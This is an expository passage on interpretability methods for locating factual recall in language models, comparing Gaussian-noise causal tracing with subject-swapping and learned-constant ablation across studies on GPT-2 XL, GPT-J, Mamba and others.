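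An experimenter could easily apply the same test to causal tracing. If the restored state brings back "Seattle" only while some neurons exceed their natural ranges, the noise has probably helped to create the effect. The published test forces neurons into range only at the last token, so the experimenter would have to extend it to the subject's tokens, where the noise is added.

### Whether models can detect the noise

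Models can also report when noise has been added to their activations. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. Each model processed two sentences, one of them with Gaussian noise added to its activations, and was asked which sentence had been perturbed. Once the noise was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

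The researchers checked that the noise didn't just make the models favour the perturbed sentence. When asked which sentence was about animals, for example, the models still answered correctly at least 95% of the time over a range of noise levels that they could detect. For most models, the lower probability of perturbed sentences didn't explain the results either. Olmo3.1-32B could locate noise better than chance before any fine-tuning, so the ability doesn't depend on training a model to talk about itself.

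This supports the view that Gaussian noise leaves a trace unlike that of ordinary text and that this trace lasts until the model answers. But Fornasiere and colleagues added noise to the outputs of every attention and MLP module at every layer, not to the input embeddings. Their closest setup to causal tracing perturbed only the first third of the layers, which worked slightly better than perturbing all of them.

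Noise that a model detects may also be too weak for causal tracing, which has to stop the model from recalling a fact. In the tested range, models noticed the noise and still answered easy questions. Qwen3-32B, for instance, could not detect noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, but still answered the control questions well at 0.22. These values refer to module outputs, so they don't translate into a value of *k*.

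*Latent Introspection* (2026) found a different result for noise in later layers. The paper asked a model whether someone had injected a concept into its activations, and added either a concept vector or, as a control, a random vector of the same length in layers 21 to 42. The random vectors hardly changed the probability of "yes" in 15 of 16 prompting conditions. In the other condition they raised it by 10.9 percentage points, compared with 45.1 for concept vectors. The model may still have registered the noise when it answered "no", since the question was about concepts and not about disturbances in general. How much a model can report seems to depend on the question and on the strength and location of the noise, and neither experiment added noise to the embeddings alone.

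## Noise compared with swapping in another subject

Token replacement corrupts a prompt without producing unfamiliar vectors. The experimenter swaps the subject for another real subject with the same number of tokens and a different answer. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" becomes "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and the right answer changes from "Paris" to "Kyoto". The experimenter then runs the trace as usual, copying states from the Eiffel Tower run into the Kinkakuji run.

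The two prompts must have the same number of tokens because each state is copied to the same position in the other prompt. If one name were a token longer, the state for "city" would be copied to the position of "the".

Replacement is the older method. Vig and colleagues used it when they changed "nurse" to "man". Zhang and Nanda compared it with noise on factual recall and found that the middle-layer peak nearly disappears under replacement.

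### The paired-facts experiment

Zhang and Nanda built a dataset of 145 prompt pairs, PairedFacts, from the facts that Meng and colleagues had collected. The prompts in a pair have the same number of GPT-2 tokens but different answers. One pair is about the developers of the Wii MotionPlus (Nintendo) and the Chromebook Pixel (Google), and another is about the sports of Honus Wagner (baseball) and Don Shula (football). Each prompt serves once as the clean prompt and once as its partner's corruption, which gives 290 traces. GPT-2 XL gives the right answer an average probability of 49.0% and a logit 6.85 higher than that of the partner's answer.

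They ran the same facts with noise of *k* = 3 on the subject. Under both corruptions they restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, in windows of three, five and ten layers. Noise gave a clear peak near layer 16. Under replacement that peak was "not salient at all", and across the window sizes the noise peak was two to five times higher. The gap appeared with both probability and logit difference. (Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects in the first three layers, because GPT-2's first MLP module strongly affects the output on any task.)

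Restoring one MLP layer at a time produced at most a weak peak in the middle layers with either corruption. The results therefore differ mostly in the effect of restoring several layers together.

GPT-2 large, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL, showed the same gap with windows of three and five layers. For GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda traced the facts under both corruptions but compared only probability and logit difference, not the heights of the peaks. As in GPT-2 XL, the last subject token appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

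In GPT-2 XL, replacement also gives a different ratio from noise between the summed effects at the last subject token and those at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, *k* = 3 | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With either score, replacing the subject makes the last subject token matter more, relative to the middle subject tokens, than adding noise does. The replacement results therefore weaken Meng and colleagues' claim about the middle layers but support their claim about the last subject token. That support is modest because these sums include the first three layers and the ratios don't measure the size of the effects.

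### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Subject swapping uses pairs of prompts, each serving as the corrupted version of the other. On average, the model therefore prefers the wrong answer on the swapped prompt as strongly as it prefers the right answer on the clean one. In GPT-2 XL, swapping lowers the logit difference from 6.85 to −6.85, a total effect of 13.7. Noise doesn't point to any particular wrong answer, so if it completely erased the model's preference, the logit difference would fall to about 0 and the total effect would be half as large.

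This matters a lot when the score is probability. Suppose an invented fact has only two possible answers, and restoring a window recovers 30% of the lost logit difference under either corruption. The probability of the right answer rises from 50% to 89% under noise, a gain of 39 points, but only from 0.1% to 6% under replacement, a gain of about 6 points. With real facts the ratio between the two gains would probably be different, since many other answers compete and noise usually pushes the probability of the right one well below 50%.

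The normalised logit difference avoids this problem if the modules' contributions simply add up. Suppose a window of layers adds 2 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, −2 on the swapped prompt and nothing on the noised one. Restoring it gains 4 of 13.7 logits under replacement and 2 of 6.85 under noise, or 29% in both cases. Zhang and Nanda used this normalisation and still found a much weaker peak under replacement, so the restored layers must interact differently with the rest of the model in the two cases.

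### Results from other tasks

Noise sometimes gives a less sharp peak than swapping in other values. Zhang and Nanda also gave GPT-J prompts with two solved arithmetic problems followed by an unsolved one, and corrupted the numbers in the last problem. They restored single MLP layers at the last token of the prompt. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers with other random numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two peaks were about equally sharp.

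This experiment differs from the factual one in the model, the task, the token and the number of layers restored, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result. But the reversal is evidence against a general rule that noise inflates peaks.

In two other tasks, noise gave scattered results. One was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda restored every attention head in GPT-2 small on 300 prompts. For replacement, they changed "45" to "01". These are the helpful heads that each corruption detected, written as layer and head number:

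| Score | Replacement | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
| Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |

Zhang and Nanda describe the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint, which is a little strong, because the sets share two or three heads under each score. Tracing with noise still missed head 8.11 under both scores. It also made head 6.1 look helpful when scored by probability and harmful when scored by logit difference.

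They judged the replacement results reasonable because heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 also appear in earlier studies of this task. But those studies used the same "01" replacement, so some of the agreement is expected.

In the other task, a four-layer model made only of attention heads had to complete an argument name in the documentation of a Python function. When effects were measured by logit difference, noise picked out seven helpful heads at the last token, while replacement picked out four. Noise also detected several heads with negative effects. When effects were measured by probability, both corruptions detected the same two heads, 3.0 and 3.6, which earlier work had identified as the ones that copy the name.

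Noise and replacement can also give similar results on the sentences about John and Mary. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", both methods, scored by logit difference, found the same three name-mover heads and the same two heads that work against the answer. Neither found the heads that steer the name movers, although corrupting the second "John" had revealed them. Changing which token was corrupted affected the results more than switching between noise and replacement.

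### Whether a smaller peak means an artifact

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever it is possible, but they warn only that noise could conceivably give illusory results. They don't conclude from the paired facts that noise created the middle-layer peak. Later papers sometimes omit this caution. For example, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) cites Zhang and Nanda as having demonstrated that noise can produce illusory results.

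The peak could also shrink because the two corruptions remove different information. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum preserves everything that follows from both being famous European landmarks, such as the fact that the answer is a European city. Restoring clean states can then reveal only where the model handles the difference between the two landmarks. Noise makes both the shared and the distinguishing information hard to use, so restoration can reveal where the model handles either.

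Heimersheim and Nanda prefer real prompts to noise mainly because the choice of prompt controls which components patching finds. In their example, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" is replaced with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching will then find components that distinguish one leader from another, but not those that register that the subject is a politician or that the answer is a country. They mention as a secondary advantage that real prompts keep the model closer to its training data.

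Information shared by the two subjects could easily produce a higher peak in probability with noise than with swapping. Suppose a window of MLP layers contributes only the information that the subject is a European landmark, which is true of both subjects. Restoring that window makes "Paris" more likely in a noised prompt but does nothing in the swapped prompt, where the model already has that information.

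But the same window would raise the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" equally, leaving the logit difference unchanged. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it cancels such general boosts. The gap between noise and replacement remains in the logit difference, so shared information can't produce it just by raising both answers equally. It would have to work indirectly, for instance if later attention heads extract a city only from tokens represented as places. Restoring "this is a place" might then let those heads extract a specific fact that other states already carry.

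In GPT-2 XL, restoring a single window achieved more under noise than under replacement. This is unexpected if noise disturbs more of the computation, because more of what the window depends on would still be damaged, so restoring it should achieve less. Heimersheim and Nanda advise keeping the two prompts similar partly because this makes restoration more sensitive.

A competing answer might explain the difference. In the swapped prompt, the token's embedding and the layers outside the restored window still represent the Colosseum coherently, so later layers can still recall "Rome" from them, and the clean MLP outputs have to outweigh that. In the noised prompt, nothing points firmly to another city, so a modest clean signal may be enough to determine the answer. If so, both measurements are accurate, but noise shows what a window can contribute when there is no competing answer.

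Noise may also create part of the peak by feeding the layers vectors unlike any in their training. The disturbed attention heads in GPT-2 small make this plausible, but they were found in a different task. The paired-facts results alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Recall sites found without noise

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) found the recall site at the last subject token without using noise, which suggests that noise is not its only source. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, they traced 400 facts by swapping subjects. For each fact they picked a random partner with the same relation and a different answer, such as Pelé (soccer) for Michael Jordan (basketball). Their main model, Mamba-2.8b, is a recurrent network with no attention heads or MLP modules.

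Restoring hidden states at the last subject token had strong effects in the early and middle layers, up to about layer 46. In later layers, the strong effects were at the last token of the prompt.

Some early effect at the subject is nearly inevitable when the two prompts differ only in the subject, because whatever distinguishes Jordan from Pelé must sit at the subject's tokens until the model moves it to the end of the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues' results for Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size that they traced for comparison, are more informative. They restored its MLP outputs in ten-layer windows and found effects at the early site but not at the end of the prompt, the same pattern Meng and colleagues had found with noise.

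This is some evidence against the MLP site being purely an artifact, but it doesn't contradict the paired-facts result. Sen Sharma and colleagues did not test noise on the same facts, and a peak one half or one fifth as high as the noise peak could still stand out when plotted alone. Ten-layer windows also tend to amplify weak peaks.

Another experiment without noise suggests that any single MLP layer plays a small role. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) took activations at the last token of one subject and inserted them at the last token of another. Replacing an MLP layer's whole output did not make the model give the first subject's answer, which agrees with Zhang and Nanda's weak single-layer peaks. Replacing only the component along one specially trained direction often produced that answer, but the paper argues that such directions can be misleading.

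Noise can also hide a middle-layer effect. Golovanevsky and colleagues studied BLIP and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about images. When they swapped an image for one that differed in a single respect, such as a goat in place of a puppy, restoring MLP modules had the largest effects in the early and middle layers. When they added Gaussian noise to the image instead, only the last layer stood out, which matches the earlier finding for BLIP. Altered images from an image generator gave a pattern close to the one from natural image pairs.

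They take other studies' findings that the middle layers are important as a sign that the image pairs are more reliable, but one of those studies, by Meng and colleagues, used Gaussian noise. The comparison shows that either corruption can make a layer look important when the other doesn't, but agreement with an earlier noise result can't establish which one is right.

### What could separate the explanations

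Choosing the replacement subjects deliberately would help show why swapping gives a lower peak than noise. If a competing answer suppresses the peak, replacing the Eiffel Tower with a tower the model knows nothing about should raise it, since the model has no rival answer to recall. If information shared by the two subjects suppresses it, the peak should rise with a well-known replacement of a different kind, which has a firm answer but shares little with the original. If the peak stays low with both replacements and appears only with noise, the unfamiliar vectors that noise creates are the most likely cause.

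Sorting the 145 pairs in Zhang and Nanda's dataset by how similar their subjects are would give a first look at whether the peak grows as the subjects share less, and would need no new prompts. At least one pair has subjects of different kinds, the Schreckhorn (a mountain in the Alps) and Afghanistan, in a question about continents.

A second control changes where the restored state comes from. The experimenter noises the Eiffel Tower prompt as usual, then inserts a state from the clean Colosseum prompt. If "Paris" recovers as well as it does with the Eiffel Tower's own state, the restoration has repaired something general rather than supplying the fact.

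Lu and colleagues ran a control of this kind on Qwen3. Restoring their selected expert's contribution from the matching fact raised the logit difference by 0.463, while restoring contributions shuffled between facts lowered it by 0.032. The recovery at that site therefore depended on the matching fact and wasn't a generic repair of the damage from noise. But the site was the last token of the prompt, in layer 44 of 48, so the result is weak evidence about the middle layers at the subject.

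*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) shows why a control is needed. It examined models that had learned facts only as plain statements and often failed to give them in a list format. The researchers took the hidden state at the point where a statement calls for the answer and inserted it in the list prompt, which raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 60% to over 99%. A state from a different fact worked just as well, and so did the state after "The weather today is", which mentions no country. A random vector of the same length reduced accuracy to zero.

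The inserted state evidently helped the model retrieve whichever fact the prompt was about. An experimenter who tried only the matching state could have concluded that it contained the fact.

A comparison should use the same facts and wording for every corruption. The three phrasings about the Eiffel Tower in *KnowledgeDebugger* peaked as much as eight layers apart, a gap that could easily hide a shift caused by the corruption. Reporting logits for both answers, and for a third city that belongs to neither subject, would also show whether a window raises "Paris" or only lowers "Rome".

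No published study seems to have compared noise and replacement on factual recall in a model newer than GPT-J. Recent work generally uses one or the other:

- Choe and colleagues, Park and Jo, and Lu and colleagues all traced facts with noise.
- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) patched between real pairs from CounterFact, such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", in Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen model. The prompts also listed the possible answers, so the model could choose from the list instead of recalling the country unaided.
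- *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) used both corruptions, but for different purposes. Patching with noise helped to find the representations involved in recall, and patching between two real facts tested what those representations do.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* makes the closest comparison in a larger model, using neutral words, but it studies a planted trigger rather than a fact.

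### The limits of replacement

Token alignment restricts which facts an experimenter can use. Zhang and Nanda's 145 pairs are few compared with the 21,919 records in CounterFact, and the two traces from each pair are not independent because they use the same prompts. Pairs that match in GPT-2's tokenizer may not match in another model's, so an experimenter who compares models may have to rebuild the set or keep only the pairs that align in every model. Garg and Beck faced the same limit with damaged text and dropped any example whose clean and damaged versions had different token counts.

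Subjects of equal length can have tokens that play different roles. In the Eiffel Tower pair, "The" lines up with the first piece of "Kinkakuji". A trace at the early subject tokens compares an article with part of a name, so differences between tokens there are hard to interpret. The last tokens match better, since "Tower" and "Temple" both name a kind of building.

Sen Sharma and colleagues' stated rule for choosing partners requires the same relation and a different answer, but not the same number of tokens. This allows many more pairs, but copied states may then need to be matched by role, such as last subject token to last subject token, instead of by position.

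The choice of partner prompt also determines what the trace can find. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". The study used one set of prompts that changed the correct option's letter and another that changed its content, because each traces a different step.

In Heimersheim and Nanda's factual recall example, the prompt is about the Colosseum. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark, translating the prompt into Italian traces how it handles the language, and changing "city" to "country" traces which attribute it looks up. A single pair of prompts can't cover all three, and a component whose output is the same on both prompts will show no effect, however much the model relies on it.

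Even two partners of the same kind can give different traces. For the Eiffel Tower, the logit difference compares "Paris" with "Rome" for one partner and with "Kyoto" for another, and the partners also differ in how much they share with the original subject. Averaging over several partners for each fact would make the results depend less on the choice of partner, but it would require more runs and more names that align.

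Replacing the subject also keeps only the input natural. When the experimenter puts an Eiffel Tower state into a Colosseum prompt, the later layers receive a mixture of two subjects that no ordinary text would produce. This is a milder form of the problem with noise. Zhang and Nanda accept noise as an alternative when no suitable replacement subject exists, since it needs only the original prompt.

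## Replacing the noise with a learned constant

Noise leaves the subject's identity in the input, and swapping in another subject gives the model a competing answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) avoids both problems by replacing the subject's embeddings with a single vector, the same for every subject, trained to do as little damage as possible. When Li and Janson traced GPT-2 XL this way, the late attention site stood out much more clearly than under noise, while the MLP site at the last subject token became weaker.

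### Deletion and spoofing

Researchers often measure a component's importance by ablation, which means overwriting its value and seeing how much worse the model does. The component can be a module's output, a single neuron or, as in causal tracing, the embeddings of some tokens. Li and Janson point out that overwriting a value can hurt the model in two ways:

- *Deletion.* The original value carried information about the input, and the model no longer has it.
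- *Spoofing.* The new value brings in information of its own. It may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of the input, so that later layers produce states unlike any in training.

In their example, a classifier sees only two inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. It assigns one input to class A and the other to class B, each with probability 1. If an experimenter removes only the component's information, a sensible classifier gives each class 50%, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong class probability 1, and the loss is infinite. The classifier loses the same information in both cases, so the extra loss in the second case comes from the false information it received.

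By this standard, a natural input can still cause spoofing. Replacing "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum" gives the model real embeddings, but the model then recalls "Rome".

Li and Janson also distinguish total from partial ablation. In a total ablation, the new value is statistically independent of the input. Examples are zero, the component's average value, and its value on another prompt drawn at random. In a partial ablation, the new value may depend on the input. Adding Gaussian noise is partial because the noised embedding still depends on the clean one. Token replacement is also partial because the experimenter picks a replacement prompt that resembles the original.

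Noise therefore deletes incompletely and can also spoof, and the drop in the correct answer's probability doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The constant that does the least damage

For any constant *a*, let g(*a*) be the average damage from setting the component to *a* on every prompt:

g(*a*) = average over prompts of loss(model with the component set to *a*, unmodified model)

Optimal ablation uses the constant *b* that minimizes g. The loss measures how much the altered model's predictions differ from the original model's, not from the correct answers.

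No total ablation can do less damage than *b*. To prove this, suppose another method draws its replacement value *A* at random, independently of the prompt.

1. Consider only the cases in which *A* came out as some particular value *a*. Because *A* is independent of the prompt, the prompts in these cases are the usual mixture, so the average loss is g(*a*).
2. The method's loss over all cases is therefore the average of g(*A*) over its random draws.
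3. An average can't be lower than the smallest value it includes, and g is never lower than g(*b*).

If three candidate values have losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, choosing among them at random gives an average loss of 0.6, while always using the best one gives 0.3. If another total ablation has a higher loss than *b*, the difference must come from spoofing, because *b* gives the model no more information about the prompt than the other method does. The loss under *b* may still include some spoofing if every possible value misleads the model a little.

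The argument doesn't apply to noise. A noised embedding depends on the subject, so the prompts that produce a particular noised vector differ from the usual mix of prompts.

If the later layers were linear and the loss were a squared distance, *b* would be the component's mean. Transformers are not linear, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which may stop short of the optimum. When GPT-2 small completed sentences like the one about John and Mary, the trained constant for the median attention head or MLP module caused 33% as much loss as the mean, 18% as much as a value from a random prompt, and 11% as much as zero.

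### Tracing GPT-2 XL with a constant

For causal tracing, Li and Janson replaced the subject embeddings with a trained constant and restored clean module outputs as usual. They combined facts from Meng and colleagues with similar ones from a later collection and kept those that GPT-2 XL answered correctly with its top prediction. They trained the constants on 60% of the facts and tested on the rest.

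On the test facts, the correct answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% under *k* = 3 noise and 8.7% under the constant, so the total effect was 18.3 points for noise and 21.9 for the constant. Their noise seems to have been about as damaging as the original noise, which had a total effect of 18.6 points, although they say they scaled it separately for each coordinate.

The table gives normalised restoration effects for windows of five layers. Li and Janson normalise by dividing one average by another, and when restoration raises a fact's probability above its clean value, they don't count the excess.

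| What they restored | Noise | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the last token of the prompt, best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Attention at the last token of the prompt, average of windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| MLP outputs at the last subject token | 19.3% | 11.1% |
| MLP outputs at all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |

The best attention window under the constant covers layers 30 to 34, close to where Meng and colleagues found the late site. It recovers about 9.3 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for the best window under noise, so the different total effects don't explain the gap. The peak is 25 times the middle-layer average under the constant and three times under noise. The constant also makes the effects of some single layers visible. Restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovers more than 8%, far more than restoring other layers does.

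Spoofing could explain why noise gives small positive effects almost everywhere. Restoring a clean attention output in layer 18 also removes any false information that the layer brought over from the noised subject. This would help the model even if layer 18 plays no part in recalling the fact.

The MLP results matter more for the dispute about the middle layers. When the constant replaced the noise, the effect of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token fell from 19.3% to 11.1%, or from about 3.5 points to 2.4. Restoring them at all subject tokens worked as well as before, so the last token's share of that effect fell from 57% to 32%. Li and Janson take this as evidence against the claim that MLP layers 10 to 20 at the last subject token are a uniquely important site.

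Information left in the noised embeddings may be part of the reason, since a clean signal at the last token may help later layers use what survives at the earlier ones. The constant erases the earlier tokens completely, so all the subject information must come from the last token.

Token replacement also shrank the MLP peak at the last subject token, but it made that token more important relative to the middle ones, the opposite of what the results with the constant suggest. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, because Zhang and Nanda restored the tokens separately and added up the effects, whereas Li and Janson restored them all together, which also captures interactions between tokens.

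Li and Janson compare the heights of these MLP effects but don't discuss whether the peak layer moved. The 35.2% for all subject tokens would mean little if it came from the first few layers, because restoring the earliest MLP outputs at every subject token nearly restores the name itself. They restored only module outputs, so their comparison doesn't test the best-known result from 2022, the 47% recovery from the hidden state at layer 15.

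The baselines also suggest that GPT-2 XL uses some of the subject information that survives the noise, though far less than an ideal decoder would. If the 8.7% comes from the best constant for a run with nothing restored, the proof implies that no replacement independent of the subject could do much better, but noise left the model at 12.3%. This inference is approximate because the constant comes from gradient descent on other facts and the training loss ignores gains above the clean probability.

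### A separate constant for each restored window

In ordinary causal tracing, every layer's effect starts from the same corrupted run. Li and Janson instead train the constant that replaces the noised embeddings to minimise the loss remaining after restoration, so each restored window has its own constant and each point on the curve starts from a different corrupted run.

They report only one corrupted probability, 8.7%, although each learned constant would give its own. They probably trained one more constant with nothing restored and used the resulting probability as the common baseline. The restoration effect would then be the best result possible with a window restored minus the best with nothing restored.

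An invented example shows how this can change the peak. Suppose that only two constants are available, and the correct answer has these probabilities:

| Constant | Nothing restored | Window X restored | Window Y restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 25% |

With constant 1 for both windows, X gains 12 points and Y gains 4, so the peak is at X. If each window gets its best constant, X still gains 12 points (from 8% to 20%), but Y gains 17 (from 8% to 25%), and the peak moves to Y. Both answers are valid. Tracing with a single constant compares the windows under the same conditions, while training a constant for each window compares them under the conditions that suit each one best.

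Retraining the constant can't help a window that has no influence on the answer, because its best constant is the same as the baseline's. The 1.7% average for the middle attention layers supports this, as it leaves little room for gains from retraining alone. Retraining could help more for windows that interact strongly with the subject's embeddings. For example, gradient descent might find a constant that makes later attention heads read the restored output more strongly than they do in the clean run, which could explain part of the rise from 20.2% to 42.6%.

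Li and Janson don't report rerunning all the windows with the single baseline constant, which would show how much of the sharper peak is due to the retraining. If layers 30 to 34 still recovered around 40%, the sharper peak would be due to removing the noise, while a much lower figure would point to the retraining.

### Whether the constant is an ordinary input

Nothing in the training keeps the constant close to a real token's embedding. It starts as an average, which need not resemble any single token, and gradient descent can move it anywhere that lowers the loss. If the same vector replaces the embedding of every subject token, as the method's description suggests, "The Space Needle" becomes four copies of a vector that never appeared in the model's training.

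Li and Janson respond that almost any intervention is off-distribution, because the values inside a network depend so closely on one another that changing some of them nearly always produces a combination that never occurs naturally. They care instead about whether the new value gives later layers misleading information, and they choose the constant by its effect on the output. Grant and colleagues similarly separate harmless from harmful divergence from natural values.

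However, a low loss shows only that the model's answer is close to its usual one, and the model may have computed it differently. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model did not use for the task before. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Liu and Chen explain that this is hard to check because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

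Li and Janson tested whether trained constants can make unrelated parts of a model perform a task. They kept a random subset of the connections in GPT-2 small, replaced everything else with trained constants, and measured the loss on the name-completion task. Random subsets had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a subset chosen by their search method, so training constants was far from enough to make arbitrary parts perform the task. The constants did help somewhat, since the random subsets had higher losses with means (4.53) or with values from other prompts (6.53).

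This test covers a small model and a task whose prompt contains the answer. For causal tracing, a closer control would restore the module outputs from a different fact and train a new constant for that case. If the model still recovered "Seattle", the recovery would be due to the constant rather than the restored outputs.

The subject's embeddings may also be a hard case for the method. Li and Janson note that when a component normally gives strong and exact information, there may be no value that works as a compromise between inputs. A token embedding gives such information because it always identifies one particular token, and GPT-2's vocabulary has no token for an unknown name. Training the model to accept a blank value would solve this but produce a different model, and Li and Janson expect that such training would spread each computation over more components, making it harder to localise.

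### Cost and later work

A constant has only as many numbers as an embedding (1,600 in GPT-2 XL), but tracing requires many constants. Li and Janson restored attention or MLP outputs at three choices of token position, in windows of one, five and nine layers, which makes about 800 combinations for a 48-layer model. They ran all the paper's experiments on a single A100 graphics processor, so the computation is manageable at this scale. A model with 30 billion parameters would need far more computation for each training step.

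The need for data may be a greater obstacle. An experimenter can use noise to trace a single fact without any training data, but learning a constant requires a training set of similar facts, and the constant's value depends on that set. A constant trained mainly on landmarks might bias the model toward answering with a city, while one trained mainly on athletes might bias it toward a sport.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a paper from October 2026 on how networks compensate for disabled components, raises a more general problem with fixed values. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats every replacement as a dose on a continuous scale:

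dose = 2 × (neutral value − replacement value) / contrast

The contrast is the difference between the two prompts in a pair. If a replacement lies 0.5 below the neutral value, a pair with a contrast of 4 gets a dose of 0.25, while a pair with a contrast of 0.5 gets a dose of 2. The paper makes this point about zeros, means and values from other prompts, but it also applies to a learned constant, which is fixed too. A learned constant may do the least damage on average and still disturb some facts much more than others.

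Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether a model makes the same mistakes when some of its attention heads are replaced with constants. They kept the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as GPT-2 small's mechanism for the name-completion task and replaced the others with learned constants. The reduced model gave the same answer as the full model on nearly every prompt the full model got right, but on only 10.0% of the prompts the full model got wrong. Replacing the other heads with means reproduced 15.2% of the errors. Replacing them with values from other prompts reproduced 40.6%, but also lost some of the correct answers.

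Learned constants reproduced more errors than means did for some other sets of components, so the weakness isn't peculiar to them. But this weakness shows that a constant can preserve the right answers while losing part of the computation. Causal tracing can't reveal this problem if experimenters trace only facts the model gets right. A stricter test would include facts that GPT-2 XL gets confidently wrong and check whether restoration brings back the same wrong answer.

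Few researchers have adopted the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists it as an option but uses zeros for its main experiments and means as a check. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses means, but acknowledges earlier objections that using means can push a model off-distribution and remove variation the model relies on. Both objections also apply to a learned constant. No published study seems to have repeated the GPT-2 XL comparison on a newer model.
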